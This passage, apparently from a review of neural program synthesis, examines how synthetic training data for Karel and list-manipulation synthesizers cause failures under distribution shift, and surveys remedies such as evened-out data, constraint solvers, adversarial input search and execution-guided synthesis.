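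These programs are harder than average, so some of the drop would have happened with any training data, but difficulty probably doesn't account for all of it. On the original test set, Shin and colleagues found that the same kind of network solved 48.6% of the programs longer than 30 tokens, though with 50 candidates to check against the examples. Programs with nested control flow were rare in the training data, and they did not report training a network on more of them, so it is unclear how much of the failure better data would have prevented.

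Difficulty can't explain the network's failures on programs that contain only actions. These programs have no loops or conditions to infer, and a simple search algorithm can often find them. The network solved 99.24% of those in the original test set. Shin and colleagues then listed every sequence of the five actions at each length from one to eight, up to 500 per length, and made ten tasks from each sequence, using input grids from the original training data. The five programs of length one gave 50 tasks, and the network solved eight of them (16%). Its accuracy rose as the programs got longer, the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty were the cause.

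When they compared the two kinds of program, they found the gap mentioned earlier. Every program in the original training and test sets contains at least two actions and at least one move. A filter caused this support shift, and the original test set went through the same filter, so the problem did not show up in the 99.24% score.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The second column of the table below gives the calculated share of all action sequences of each length that contain at least one move. The network's accuracy followed this share, staying 4 to 12 points below it at every length.

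| Actions in the program | Sequences with at least one move | Accuracy, original training data | Accuracy, action-only programs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16.00% | 20.00% |
| 2 | 36% | 30.00% | 41.60% |
| 3 | 49% | 44.24% | 52.24% |
| 4 | 59% | 52.88% | 61.72% |
| 5 | 67% | 56.56% | 63.04% |
| 6 | 74% | 66.94% | 72.20% |
| 7 | 79% | 67.16% | 72.74% |
| 8 | 83% | 73.06% | 78.12% |

To repair the gap, the researchers added 20,000 random action-only programs of each length from 1 to 20 to the training data and trained a new network, whose results are in the last column. Its accuracy on the original test set was 71.8%, close to the earlier 73.52%, and it did better on action-only programs of every length. Shin and colleagues call this a clear improvement, but it is smaller than their diagnosis would suggest. Only five one-action programs exist, and the new training data contained 20,000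 samples of them, yet the network still failed on 40 of the 50 one-action tasks.

Something else must also have been wrong, and the researchers allow for differences they had not discovered. One possible difference is that a full list of sequences includes pointless ones, such as a left turn followed by a right turn, while Bunel and colleagues had removed these from their data.

An earlier workshop version of the study included a test that the final paper left out. Shin and colleagues divided the training programs by whether they had an odd or even number of tokens, and trained one network on each group. The network trained on odd lengths reproduced the exact program for 36.03% of the odd-length test tasks and 0.84% of the even-length ones. Whether a program's length is odd or even has nothing to do with what it does, but the network had learned to write almost only odd-length programs.

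Generalization accuracy fell much less, from 59.26% to 41.69%, and the network trained on even lengths showed a similar pattern. Aliasing helped, because a program can often be rewritten to a different length. For example, turning right twice takes two tokens written out and five as a loop. The odd-length network could often find an odd-length program that did the same job as the even-length one, at least on the six grids. The test shows that the networks pick up accidental properties of the generator, and that exact-match accuracy overstates the harm.

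### Evening out the training data

Shin and colleagues proposed directly controlling the distribution of salient variables in the training data, meaning measurable features whose distribution matters. For Karel's grids, they chose the size, the proportion of cells with walls, the proportion with markers, the number of markers in a marked cell and the number of examples shown. For programs, they chose the length, the number of loops and conditionals, and how deeply these are nested. Generators rarely produce an even spread of such features. For example, expanding a grammar at random gives little control over program length.

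Their remedy is a filter that works on top of any generator. It draws a sample, measures the salient variable and looks up how often that value has occurred so far. If p is the frequency of this value and p_min the frequency of the rarest value, the filter keeps the sample with probability

(p_min + ε) / (p + ε),

where ε is a small number that the researcher sets. Samples with common values are mostly thrown away, and samples with the rarest value are always kept.

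Suppose a generator produces short programs 50% of the time, medium ones 30% and long ones 20%. With ε = 0, the filter keeps 40% of the short programs (0.2/0.5), two thirds of the medium ones and all of the long ones. This leaves 60% of the samples, split equally among the three lengths. With ε = 0.1, the filter keeps 50% of the short programs, 75% of the medium ones and all of the long ones. This leaves 67.5% of the samples, of which about 37% are short, 33% medium and 30% long.

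A positive ε saves time when some value is very rare. If a variable has ten values and the rarest occurs once in a thousand samples, making the dataset perfectly even means discarding 99% of the samples. Shin and colleagues prove that with a positive ε the generator needs on average at most 1 + 1/ε draws for each sample kept, which is 41 draws for ε = 0.025.

The filter can only discard programs that the generator produces, so it could not have supplied the missing one-action programs, and the researchers had to write new ones. It also leaves the mix within each group unchanged. If nearly all the long programs contain a loop, nearly all of them still will after the filter has evened out program length.

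For Karel's grids, the researchers could set the features directly, without the filter. They kept the original training programs but paired them with new grids, drawn evenly in the same way as the test grids on which the first network had scored 27.9%. They also varied the number of examples shown during training from one to five. The network trained on this data solved between 62.78% and 80.19% of the tasks on the twelve narrow test sets. The largest gain was on the set with 5% walls, 85% marker cells and high counts, where accuracy rose from 0.04% to 68.99%.

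The evenly trained network may have done well only because its training data included some grids of every kind tested. The researchers say they intended this. They also trained other networks on one narrow distribution each. These networks solved 60% to 70% of the tasks on grids like those they were trained on, but their accuracy on the other narrow sets was usually very low. The evenly trained network did about as well on each set as the network trained on that kind of grid, so the wider coverage barely reduced its accuracy, at least on these sets.

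### A replication with a smaller drop

Shin and colleagues did not publish their twelve test sets, so Suh and Timen rebuilt them from the description for *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020). They also trained networks on the original data and on evenly drawn grids. The method they proposed, which searches for grids on which the current network fails, did about as well on Karel as evenly drawn grids. The table compares the two studies, with averages for the first calculated from its twelve separate results.

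| | Original training data | Evenly drawn grids |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set, Shin and colleagues | 73.52% | no figure given |
| Original test set, Suh and Timen | 73.44% | 60.68% |
| Average of twelve shifted sets, Shin and colleagues | 10.68% | 69.65% |
| Average of twelve shifted sets, Suh and Timen | 29.61% | 62.46% |

The drop is real, but its size is uncertain. Both studies found that a network scoring above 73% on the original test set solved less than a third of the shifted tasks. In the replication, however, the lowest score for the network trained on the original data was 18.77% across the twelve sets, compared with 0.04% in the first study. The replication partly reproduced the first study's pattern. On the grids with the most markers, accuracy fell from 42.52% with mostly low counts to 18.77% with mostly high ones.

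Suh and Timen looked for the cause of the difference. They noticed that 69.37% of 2,500 programs would be 1,734.25 programs, so Shin and colleagues must have left some programs out of their test sets, presumably because they could not find grids that used every branch. Suh and Timen varied the number of attempts before giving up on a program, as well as the number and sizes of the grids, and got about 30% each time. Their best guess is that the network in the first study had settled on poor parameters in training.

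If so, the poor parameters did not show up on the original test set, where the two networks scored within a tenth of a point of each other. Two networks with the same design, training data and test score could then differ by a factor of almost three on unfamiliar grids. This would illustrate the earlier point that training data do not determine what a network does outside them, so its behaviour there depends on chance variation in training.

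But the two studies also built their grids differently. Shin and colleagues put markers in a fixed share of all cells, while Suh and Timen applied that share only to the cells without walls. In the sets with 65% walls and 25% markers, Suh and Timen's grids therefore have markers in about 9% of all cells instead of 25%, and grids with few markers were probably easier for the original network. This can't fully explain the gap between the studies' scores, because on the sets with 5% walls the two methods mark nearly the same number of cells, and the scores still differ by about 23 points on average. Suh and Timen also treat every grid as a valid input for every program, whereas Shin and colleagues count a grid as invalid if the program crashes by walking into a wall or trying to pick up a marker that isn't there.

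Training on even grids also made the network worse on the original kind of data. Shin and colleagues describe this loss as minor, but in the replication it was almost 13 points. A researcher who compared the two networks only on the original test set would choose the one that fails on most unfamiliar grids. The original dataset nevertheless remained a standard benchmark, and in 2021 *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* used it to train and evaluate all its Karel models.

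### Arithmetic and student exercises

To see whether the problem was specific to Karel, Shin and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much simpler task called Calculator. The network reads an expression such as 5+4*(2+3) one character at a time and outputs the last digit of the result, here 5, without writing a program. They generated training expressions in two ordinary ways, by expanding a grammar at random and by using a sampler from tensor2tensor, an open-source deep learning library. They tested the networks on a mixture of four kinds of expression: these two, expressions with long runs of additions or multiplications, and expressions with evenly balanced nesting.

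Without the filter, the network trained on the grammar's expressions reached 78.25% and the one trained on the library's expressions 83.83%. The researchers then applied the filter to one feature at a time, such as the length of the expression or the number of brackets. Filtering helped for every feature, by an average of 5.00 points for the grammar and 2.84 for the library. The researchers suppose the gains were smaller than in Karel because the task is simpler. The filter also changed the data less, removing only 14% to 47% of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each feature's distribution and a uniform one, while the Karel experiment redrew the grids from scratch.

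The test closest to real use had 36 Karel problems written as student exercises, taken from the Stanford course and from Hour of Code, a programme that introduces beginners to programming. The network trained on the original data solved four, and the network trained on evenly drawn grids solved seven. Both had always been trained with five examples per task, but the exercises come with fewer, often only one. When the researchers varied the number of examples in training, the network trained on the original grids solved 12 problems and the one trained on evenly drawn grids solved 11.

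Shin cites the rise from four to seven in the thesis as evidence that the new training data help on real problems. The later result weakens this evidence, because the advantage of even grids disappeared once both networks had trained with varying numbers of examples. Differences of three problems and one problem out of 36 are also small enough to be chance. The rise from four to 12 is more convincing, but it came from varying the number of examples, with the original grids unchanged. Shin and colleagues point out that the grids in the exercises resemble the original training grids in the features they had measured, so there was little for even grids to correct. They also note that many of the exercises need longer programs than those in the synthetic test set. The better networks still failed on two thirds of the problems.

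Training on an even distribution therefore helps when the test data differ from the original data in one of the features that the researcher evened out, but it may reduce accuracy when they don't.

### Choosing the features by hand

The method depends on a person knowing which features matter, and Shin and colleagues name this as one of its main limitations. For example, their list of salient variables left out whether a program contains a move. They found the rule that every program contains a move only because the network had failed on programs that looked easy, and they then compared the two sets of programs. The list also left out whether a program undoes its own steps.

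A longer list would not fully solve the problem either. Evening out each feature separately leaves the combinations uneven, so a dataset can have plenty of large grids and plenty of high marker counts but few large grids with high marker counts. Evening out the combinations quickly becomes impractical. Five features with ten values each have 100,000 combinations, so a dataset of a million programs would have only about ten examples of each. Many combinations would also be impossible, because the program has to run on the grid. The researchers suggested that a learning algorithm might one day choose the features automatically.

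## Better example generators: constraint solving and adversarial search (2019-2020)

Shin and colleagues could repair the Karel data by drawing grids evenly, because almost any grid is a usable input for almost any program. That doesn't work for programs on lists of integers, such as those in DeepCoder's language. Suh and Timen describe a program that removes the odd numbers from a list and returns the first number left, which fails on every list that contains only odd numbers. The squaring programs from the earlier example accept only numbers between -15 and 15. Evenly drawn inputs would suit some programs but make others fail on nearly every draw.

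The filter that Shin and colleagues proposed, which discards samples with common values, hardly helps either. Suh and Timen tried it on list programs with four salient variables: the smallest and largest integers in the inputs, and the lengths of the shortest and longest lists. It removed only 10.7% of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data and a uniform distribution. On Karel's grids, it removed 93.7% for markers and 99.7% for walls.

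To get better inputs, Clymo and colleagues constructed them with a constraint solver. In 2020, Suh and Timen searched for the kinds of input on which a trained synthesizer fails and added such inputs to the training data.

### The safe range and what it excludes

Balog and colleagues avoided failing inputs by computing, for each program, a range of input values that can never push a result out of bounds. Clymo and colleagues show how this works, and where it goes wrong, with a three-step program. It keeps the odd numbers in a list, adds 1 to each, and then applies ScanL1(*), which replaces every number with the product of itself and all the numbers before it.

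The sampler starts from the output, where every number must lie between -256 and 256. Suppose the list has five elements. If the numbers entering the last step lie between -3 and 3, no product can be larger than 3⁵, or 243. With 4s, the product could reach 1,024, so the safe range is -3 to 3. The step before it adds 1, so the numbers entering that step must lie between -4 and 2. Removing the even numbers doesn't change the values of the others, so the range for the program's input is also -4 to 2. The sampler draws each input value from these seven integers with equal probability.

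Many valid inputs lie outside this range. Even numbers are harmless because the first step removes them. A -1 becomes 0 in the second step and turns every later product into 0, so any number the language allows can safely follow it. Clymo and colleagues give the input [-200, 144, 25, 66, -7, 38, -1, 14, 80, 81, 155]. The odd numbers are 25, -7, -1, 81 and 155. Adding 1 gives 26, -6, 0, 82 and 156, and the running products are 26, -156, 0, 0 and 0. The program runs without trouble on this list, but the sampler could never produce it, because ten of its eleven numbers are outside the safe range.

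The restriction also distorts the outputs. The only odd numbers between -4 and 2 are -3, -1 and 1, which become -2, 0 and 2. With five-element lists, every output number is therefore zero or a power of two up to 32, with a plus or minus sign. A network can learn to recognize the program by these numbers, and it never receives an example in which 26 comes before -156. Testing on such examples would be a support shift for this program, although the program is in the training data.

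An alternative is trial and error, which *Program Synthesis using Conflict-Driven Learning* (2017) describes for the same language. Its generator can produce any valid input, but it discards a program after a fixed number of failed attempts, so it tends to exclude programs whose valid inputs are rare.

### Four generators for the same programs

Clymo and colleagues compared the safe-range sampler with three generators of their own. They split the programs into training and test sets the same way for all four, so only the inputs differed.

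Biased sampling is trial and error with a preference for small numbers, which are valid for more programs. The generator picks a list length at random and draws a number r from an exponential distribution with rate λ = 0.001. It then draws the list's elements uniformly from -r to r and runs the program. If the output is out of range, it tries again with a new r, for up to 500 attempts. Some programs return an empty list for most inputs, so both this generator and the safe-range sampler reject empty outputs until they have used 90% of their attempts.

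The other two generators use a constraint solver, a tool that looks for values that meet given conditions. Balog and colleagues give the example of x < y and y < -100. A solver finds suitable integers easily, while a search that tries one value after another needs many attempts. Clymo and colleagues translated each program into a formula that links its input to its output. They accepted a formula that misses some valid input-output pairs, as long as every solution is a valid pair.

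Without further conditions, the solver might return the same input-output pair every time. The simple solver generator therefore adds rules where the program allows them. Each input must be non-empty, differ from its output, and be longer than a random bound. Within a set of five examples, no two inputs and no two outputs may be the same. The examples can still be very similar, because the solver's problem barely changes between calls.

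The last generator forces each new example to exercise the program differently. It starts with a few sampled examples and records, for every line of the program, whether the line changed the list's first element, last element, length, maximum or minimum. For a five-line program, this gives each example a table of 25 yes-or-no entries. The solver must find an input whose table differs in at least one entry from every earlier example's table.

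Suppose one line sorts a list, and the first example starts with its smallest element and ends with its largest. Sorting changes neither end, so the table shows no change there. A list that doesn't start with its smallest element would give a different table, so the solver could return it next. Valid examples in this language bunch around zero, so the generator also tracks how large and small the outputs are, and can direct the solver to values that sampling almost never reaches. However, the tables only have to differ somewhere, so a line can still have no visible effect in all five examples.

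### Testing each network on the other generators' data

Clymo and colleagues trained one DeepCoder-style network on each generator's data and tested all four networks on all four kinds of data. For each number k, they measured the share of test programs whose functions were all among the network's k most probable guesses. They then added up the areas under the curves of this share against k across the four kinds of test data. The table gives this total and the results of a separate test for program aliasing.

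| Generator | Name in the study | Total area | Example sets that fit another program | Other program is shorter | Other program is part of the intended one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced variation | Semantic Variation | 126.11 | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Biased sampling | Non-uniform Sampling | 123.14 | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Simple solver | Constraint Based | 118.24 | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Safe range | Restricted Domain | 114.21 | 15% | 12% | 9% |

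On each kind of test data, the network trained on that kind did best. The four networks did almost equally well on data from their own generators, so tests on that data alone would have given no reason to prefer one over another. The networks trained on sampled inputs did badly on the solvers' examples. The networks trained on the solvers' examples also did markedly worse on sampled inputs, but their drop was smaller.

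Using a solver was not enough by itself, since the network trained on the simple solver's examples did worse than the one trained on biased sampling. Forced variation beat biased sampling by 2.4% and the safe range by 10.4%. These percentages probably understate the differences in quality, because every curve reaches 100% once k covers all the functions, so much of the area under it is the same for any network. Search time gives a better idea of the size of the effect. A depth-first search using the network trained on the same kind of data as the test took about a quarter less time in total than one using the worst network.

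For the aliasing test, Clymo and colleagues sampled example sets from each generator and searched for a different program, of the same length as the intended one or shorter, that fit all the examples. They left out alternatives of the same length that fit the examples in every test set, because these might be equivalent to the intended program. The aliasing rates are minimums, since longer programs could also fit.

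With the safe-range sampler, 15% of the example sets were ambiguous, and in most of these cases the alternative program was just a part of the intended one, so at least one function had no effect on any of the five examples. For instance, filtering for positive numbers changes nothing if every list contains only positive numbers. From such a set, the network can learn only how often the generator uses the function, because the examples show no effect of it. Some of the other ambiguous sets came from functions that return a single number. With only five examples, the largest element is fairly often in the same position in every list, so MAXIMUM and ACCESS (which returns the element at a given position) give the same results. DeepCoder's network confused the same functions.

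Clymo and colleagues also varied the number of different programs in the training data. They trained networks on 90%, 20%, 10% and 1% of all programs of length three, always with 300,000 examples in total, and the results hardly changed. This was convenient because valid examples usually take less computation to generate than valid programs, and they used 10% of the programs from then on. But the training and test data in this experiment both came from biased sampling, so it doesn't show whether training on fewer programs would hurt a network on unfamiliar data.

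### Tests with the same inputs for every program

All four generators tailor the inputs to the program, so a network can learn something about the program from the inputs alone. To remove most of this information, Clymo and colleagues fixed five inputs and ran many programs on them. They kept a program only if no other program of the same length or shorter gave the same outputs. In one version of the test, nearly all input values lay between -10 and 10, while another version had many larger values.

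All four networks did better than random guessing, so they had learned something about how outputs relate to inputs. This is the study's most direct evidence that training on random data teaches a network what the functions do. The results depended on whether the fixed inputs were mostly small or mostly large, and Clymo and colleagues concluded that no generator had a large advantage. Forced variation's lead in the cross-tests therefore didn't clearly carry over to inputs that no generator had fitted to the program.

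They repeated the test with a recurrent network that predicts the functions line by line, and found that the last line of a program was easier to predict than the first. This would be expected if the networks were relying on the outputs, because each later step hides some traces of the earlier ones.

Clymo and colleagues wrote the only human-made examples themselves, for programs of two to five lines. They do not say how many they wrote, and they call the set "clearly too small to draw any serious conclusions". Still, they found it encouraging that the networks trained on the solvers' examples did well on it.

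### Searching for the inputs that break a synthesizer

With forced variation, a person still has to decide what should vary, in this case the length of a list and its first, last, largest and smallest elements. Suh and Timen proposed using the failures of a trained synthesizer to determine which data to add. They worked with PCCoder, a synthesizer from Zohar and Wolf's *Automatic Program Synthesis of Long Programs with a Learned Garbage Collector* (2018) that writes list programs one line at a time.

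The method searches a family of input distributions. Each distribution has four parameters: the lowest and highest integers and the shortest and longest lists. Within these bounds, the generator draws every value evenly. The search starts with n distributions whose integer bounds lie close to zero. It generates 100 random programs of five lines for each distribution, draws inputs, runs the programs and gives the resulting tasks to the synthesizer, with a limit of 60 seconds per task. If S is the set of tasks from one distribution, the distribution's fitness is

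F(S) = (number of tasks in S that the synthesizer fails) / (number of tasks in S).

The synthesizer fails a task (P, X, Y) if the program it returns doesn't turn X into Y. A distribution on which it fails every task has a fitness of 1.

The search keeps the m distributions with the highest fitness and makes n/m - 1 randomly altered copies of each, which brings the total back to n. In the first round, an alteration can change an integer bound by up to 250 and a list length by up to 20. These limits halve with every round.

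After the search, Suh and Timen drew new tasks from the distribution it had found, added them to the training data, retrained the synthesizer and started again. They began with 140,000 tasks from the safe-range sampler and added 160,000 more in 20 iterations. For comparison, they trained PCCoder on 300,000 tasks from each of three other sources: the safe-range sampler, the same sampler with salient variables evened out, and biased sampling. Every test set had 500 programs of each of five lengths. This table shows the share of tasks solved at length five:

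| Test data | Trained on safe range | Trained on salient variables | Trained on biased sampling | Trained on adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe range | 94.6% | 95.4% | 51.8% | 94.0% |
| Salient variables | 95.8% | 97.6% | 49.8% | 94.0% |
| Biased sampling | 18.8% | 21.8% | 97.4% | 89.0% |
| 1-to-10 | 60.4% | 62.0% | 44.0% | 70.0% |
| Small integers | 60.2% | 60.2% | 55.8% | 75.4% |

The safe-range and biased-sampling models each solved about 95% of the tasks from their own generator and did much worse on the other's. Evening out the salient variables made little difference, as expected, because the filter barely changed the data. The adversarial model did slightly worse on each generator's tasks than the model trained on that generator, but its accuracy did not drop sharply on any test set.

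### The human-like test sets

The last two rows are the closest Suh and Timen came to testing on real use. No large collection of human examples exists for this language, so they looked at the examples printed in the DeepCoder and PCCoder papers. These contained far more small, positive integers than the training data. In the 1-to-10 test set, every integer lies between 1 and 10, and the generator keeps the safe-range calculation. In the small-integers set, single numbers lie between 1 and 10, list elements lie between 1 and 255, and the generator skips that calculation.

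The adversarial model did best on both sets at every length. On the small-integers set it beat the next-best model by 8 to 16 points. On the 1-to-10 set its lead was 8 points for five-line programs but only 1.2 points (29.2% against 28.0%) for ten-line programs, which is well within chance for 500 programs.

The evidence that these sets are human-like is weak. Their programs are random, and only the inputs imitate people. Some of the printed examples may not be human either, since Zohar and Wolf write that the long programs in their appendix, along with the examples for them, came from their test data, which a generator had made. The small numbers could therefore come partly from the generator. It is still plausible that people prefer small positive numbers, but these test sets don't establish it.

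### Ambiguous tasks and hard tasks

Suh and Timen considered the objection that their search might select distributions whose examples are merely ambiguous, such as lists of zeros that many programs could have produced. They answered that any program that fits the examples counts as a solution, not only the original one, so ambiguous tasks should be easy and the failures must be due to overfitting.

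Experiments by Zohar and Wolf, who used the same definition of success, support part of this. They trained a version of PCCoder on ten examples per task. It solved 78% of the test tasks when its programs had to fit ten examples and 84% when they had to fit only five, because more programs fit five examples than ten.

But the argument assumes that every failure is due to either ambiguity or overfitting, and a task can also just be hard. Suh and Timen suggest this when discussing the 1-to-10 set, on which all four models did worse than on safe-range data. They write that small positive integers are valid inputs for an unusually large number of programs, so it may be difficult for a model, or even a person, to tell the programs apart. Such examples make a task easier because more programs fit them, but harder because they give the network fewer clues about where to search. The definition of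 success doesn't guarantee that the first effect is larger.

Training a model on the test distribution can show whether another model fails there because the tasks are hard or because it overfit. The model trained on biased-sampling data solved 97.4% of those tasks, so they are solvable, and the safe-range model's 18.8% must be due to its training. Suh and Timen did not train a model on 1-to-10 data, so it is unclear how many of the 30% of tasks that the adversarial model failed were solvable.

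The definition of success also hides the harm that ambiguous examples do to users, who want a program that is right on new inputs. Clymo and colleagues found that at least 15% of safe-range example sets also fit a different program, and a synthesizer that returned the wrong one would still count as successful in this experiment. The fitness formula likewise rates a distribution full of ambiguous examples as easy, so the loop does nothing to repair a model that resolves such examples badly.

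### Adversarial search or a mixture of data

Each of the three comparison models trained on data from one generator, while the adversarial model trained on safe-range data plus up to 20 other distributions. Its advantage could come from the search for failures or simply from the more varied data. The experiment doesn't show which, because Suh and Timen did not train a control model on a plain mixture, such as 140,000 safe-range tasks and 160,000 from biased sampling, or on distributions picked at random from the same four-parameter family.

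On each of the three generators' own data, the adversarial model did almost as well as the model trained on that generator and far better than a model trained on the wrong one. Training on a mixture would be likely to give the same results. The Karel experiment in the same study also favours this explanation, because evenly drawn grids did about as well as the adversarial search. The small-integers set is the best evidence for the search, since the adversarial model beat every other model by at least 15 points at length five on a distribution that the search could not have chosen, though a random mixture might have done the same.

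A third possibility is that the adversarial loop's data helped by making input size a less reliable clue to the program. The safe-range sampler fits the input range to each program, so the size of the inputs gives away information about the program. Biased sampling does this too, because it keeps drawing until the program accepts an input. The adversarial loop uses the same bounds for every program in a batch. If this is why its data helped, almost any distribution that ignored the program would have been useful.

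### The worst cases that the search found

Suh and Timen also used the search to make test sets. For each of the four models, they looked for the distribution on which it did worst and measured its accuracy on 100 five-line programs from that distribution.

| Model trained on | Tasks solved in its worst case | Integers | List lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe range | 6% | -43 to 58 | 16 to 19 |
| Salient variables | 9% | -6 to 5 | 10 to 20 |
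| Biased sampling | 51% | 2 to 55 | 18 to 20 |
| Adversarial data | 81% | 2 to 12 | 4 to 17 |

The low scores show weaknesses that the five ordinary test sets missed. On those sets, the model trained on evened-out salient variables never fell below 21.8% at length five, but the search found a distribution on which it solved only 9%. The ranking of the models changes too. Biased sampling looked worst in the earlier table, where its model lost on every test set except its own, but that model's worst case is far better than that of the safe-range or salient-variables model. Suh and Timen suggest that biased sampling may therefore be the best of the three. Each model was tested on a different distribution, though, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

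High worst-case scores prove much less. The adversarial model's worst score in the search was 81%, but it had solved only 70.0% of the 1-to-10 tasks. The biased-sampling model scored 51% in its worst case and 44.0% on the 1-to-10 tasks, but the 51% comes from only 100 programs, so this smaller gap could be chance. Suh and Timen explain that the 1-to-10 set is outside the family of distributions searched because its inputs also depend on the program. A worst-case score from the search shows only that a model can do at least that badly, because harder distributions may exist outside the family and the search can miss harder ones within it.

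The same gap affects training, since the loop can add only the kinds of data that the search can reach. Suh and Timen argue that choosing a family of distributions is easier than choosing salient variables or solver rules, because one can take the largest family that the search can handle. The search is slow, however, which keeps that family small. Scoring one distribution can take up to 100 minutes of computing (100 tasks at 60 seconds each), and they limited the search to programs of five lines because longer ones would have taken too long. All four worst cases have integers close to zero, which Suh and Timen take as support for the idea that small numbers make tasks harder. But the search also starts near zero, where more programs run, so it was more likely to end up there.

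### The missing comparison

Suh and Timen did not compare their adversarial model with one trained using forced variation, the generator that did best in the earlier study. They say the method was hard to reproduce because Clymo and colleagues had not explained how they translated the more complicated programs into formulas. They also considered biased sampling a good enough substitute, since forced variation had beaten it by only 2.4% in total area.

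The difficulty of reproducing the method is a fair reason for using a substitute, but the 2.4% is a poor one. By the same measure, biased sampling had beaten the safe range by only 7.8%, yet in PCCoder the two led to scores of 97.4% and 18.8% on the same test set, so a small difference in area can go with a very large difference in tasks solved. The substitute was also a different generator from the one that had come within 2.4%. Suh and Timen noticed that with λ = 0.001 the average r is 1,000, about four times the largest integer in the language, so they used λ = 0.01, which lowers the average to 100 and makes the preference for small numbers much stronger. The change may have been justified, but the earlier comparison with forced variation doesn't apply to the new version. Their results show that adversarial data beat the safe range and two modest improvements on it, but not whether they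 beat examples that a solver has chosen to exercise every program in different ways.

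## Running partial programs and learning from real tasks (2018-2026)

Evenly drawn grids, constraint solvers and adversarial search change the training data but not the synthesizer. Other methods change how the system works. In execution guidance, the system runs the unfinished program after each step, and the network uses the results to choose the next step. In wake-sleep learning, the system solves a collection of tasks and uses the solutions to rebuild its generator.

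### One line at a time

A network that writes a whole program at once receives only the inputs and outputs, so it must infer what each line would do to the data. In PCCoder, the list synthesizer by Zohar and Wolf that Suh and Timen later tested, the network picks one line, the interpreter runs it on all five examples, and the network then receives the new values together with the desired outputs.

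DeepCoder's example program, which ends by sorting a list and reversing it, shows how running a partial program makes the next line easier to find. After three of its four lines, the current value is [-68, -36, -32, -20, -12], and the desired output is [-12, -20, -32, -36, -68]. The synthesizer only has to find a line that reverses the list, which is as easy as solving a one-line task.

The training data have the same form. Zohar and Wolf ran random programs line by line and stored, for every line, the values so far, the desired outputs and the next line. A 12-line program gives 12 training items, the first with all 12 lines still to write and the last with only one. Even in a program longer than any in training, most decisions are therefore of a kind the network was trained to make. The early decisions benefit least, because at the first line of a 14-line program the network still has to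 connect the inputs to outputs 14 steps away.

The network has room for only a fixed number of variables, so Zohar and Wolf also trained it to predict which variables the rest of the program won't need. When the space runs out, the system drops the variable least likely to be needed. A beam search keeps 100 partial programs and tries ten next lines for each. If it finds no solution, it restarts with a wider beam each time until it reaches the time limit.

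The intermediate values made most of the difference. On 1,000 generated programs of length eight, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, PCCoder solved 83%. A version without the intermediate values solved 4%, about the same as the researchers' own copies of DeepCoder and RobustFill. In another experiment, Zohar and Wolf trained PCCoder on programs of up to 12 lines and tested it on 500 programs of each length, with a limit of 5,000 seconds:

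| Lines in the program | PCCoder | DeepCoder (their copy) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 63.0% |
| 8 | 91.2% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 74.0% | 7.0% |
| 12 | 67.2% | 4.0% |
| 14 | 60.4% | 2.0% |

The last row overstates success on programs longer than any in training, because a program counted as a solution if it fit the five examples, and a shorter program often did. Of the solutions that PCCoder found for the 14-line tasks, 96% had 12 lines or fewer.

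Running the program doesn't protect the network from unfamiliar inputs either. If the inputs differ from those in training, the intermediate values probably will too. PCCoder, for example, did badly on Suh and Timen's biased-sampling tasks after training on safe-range data.

### Branches and loops

PCCoder's language has no branches, so every example goes through the same lines, but a Karel program can run different lines on different grids. *Execution-Guided Neural Program Synthesis* (Chen, Liu and Song, 2019) handles this by sorting the examples as the program grows. When the network starts an if statement, it first writes the condition, which the interpreter checks on each current grid. The network then writes the "then" branch using only the grids that meet the condition, and the "else" branch using only the others. Afterwards, the system recombines the updated grids and continues.

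A while loop works similarly, because "while C, do B" means the same as "if C, do B and start the loop again". The network writes the condition, then writes the body using the grids that enter the loop.

Chen and colleagues used Bunel and colleagues' network design and training programs, but split each program into steps with the matching intermediate grids. They also trained 15 copies of each network from different random starting points. The copies failed on different tasks, so the researchers ran all 15, discarded programs that didn't fit the examples and took a majority vote among the rest.

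| Training method | One network | Vote of 15 networks | Exact matches, one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.91% | 78.80% | 39.94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.12% | 84.16% | 32.17% |
| Execution guidance | 85.08% | 91.52% | 40.88% |
| Execution guidance and reinforcement learning | 86.04% | 92.00% | 39.40% |

Execution guidance added 13 points to the ordinary network's generalization accuracy but less than one point to its exact matches. Chen and colleagues argue that exact matches mostly measure how well a network has learned the patterns of the random program sampler. They trained their network mainly on program fragments, so it had less chance to learn those patterns, and it tended to write shorter programs than the sampler did.

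Cutting up the programs also changes which tasks occur in training. The original Karel data had no one-action programs, but in the execution-guided data, a program that ends with "put down a marker" yields a training item in which only that action remains. This might have closed the gap that Shin and colleagues found, but Chen and colleagues tested only on the original test set. Their 92% doesn't measure how the method would do on one-action programs or on the grids where the earlier network failed.

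The method also needs an interpreter that can run unfinished programs. *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* calls having one the ideal scenario, but instead trains a network to approximate the intermediate results.

### Judging an unfinished program

In these two systems, the search ranks partial programs by the probability the network assigned to their steps, but a program with probable first steps can still fail. In *Write, Execute, Assess*, Ellis, Nye and colleagues (2019) added a second network that uses the current results to estimate the chance that the program will succeed. They called their setup a REPL, or read-eval-print loop, after the interactive prompt at which programmers type a line and immediately see its result.

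The researchers first trained the step-choosing network on random programs. They then had it attempt random tasks and trained the judging network to predict, from each intermediate state, whether the attempt would end in a correct program. At test time, the system uses a procedure called sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of partial programs. Each round, it extends every program by one sampled step, runs them all, and resamples the population so that promising programs get more copies and unpromising ones disappear.

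One of their two domains was drawing, where a program must reproduce a given picture or 3D object by adding and subtracting simple shapes. The system trained on random scenes with up to 13 shapes and was tested on scenes with up to 30 shapes in 2D and 20 in 3D. In 3D, the full system found programs of up to 19 lines, while the best version missing one of its components reached only three. In 2D the difference was much smaller, 22 lines against 19. The test is easier than the maximum sizes suggest, because the researchers sampled the number of shapes in each scene from one up to the maximum. If every number was equally likely, 43% of the 2D scenes and 65% of the 3D scenes had no more than 13 shapes.

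The other domain was text editing in a modified RobustFill language. The researchers had to change the language because a function with only some of its arguments produces no result. An existing set of test problems proved too easy, so they wrote 87 harder ones. The training programs had about eight steps on average and at most 30, yet the system regularly wrote programs of 40 or more steps for the test problems.

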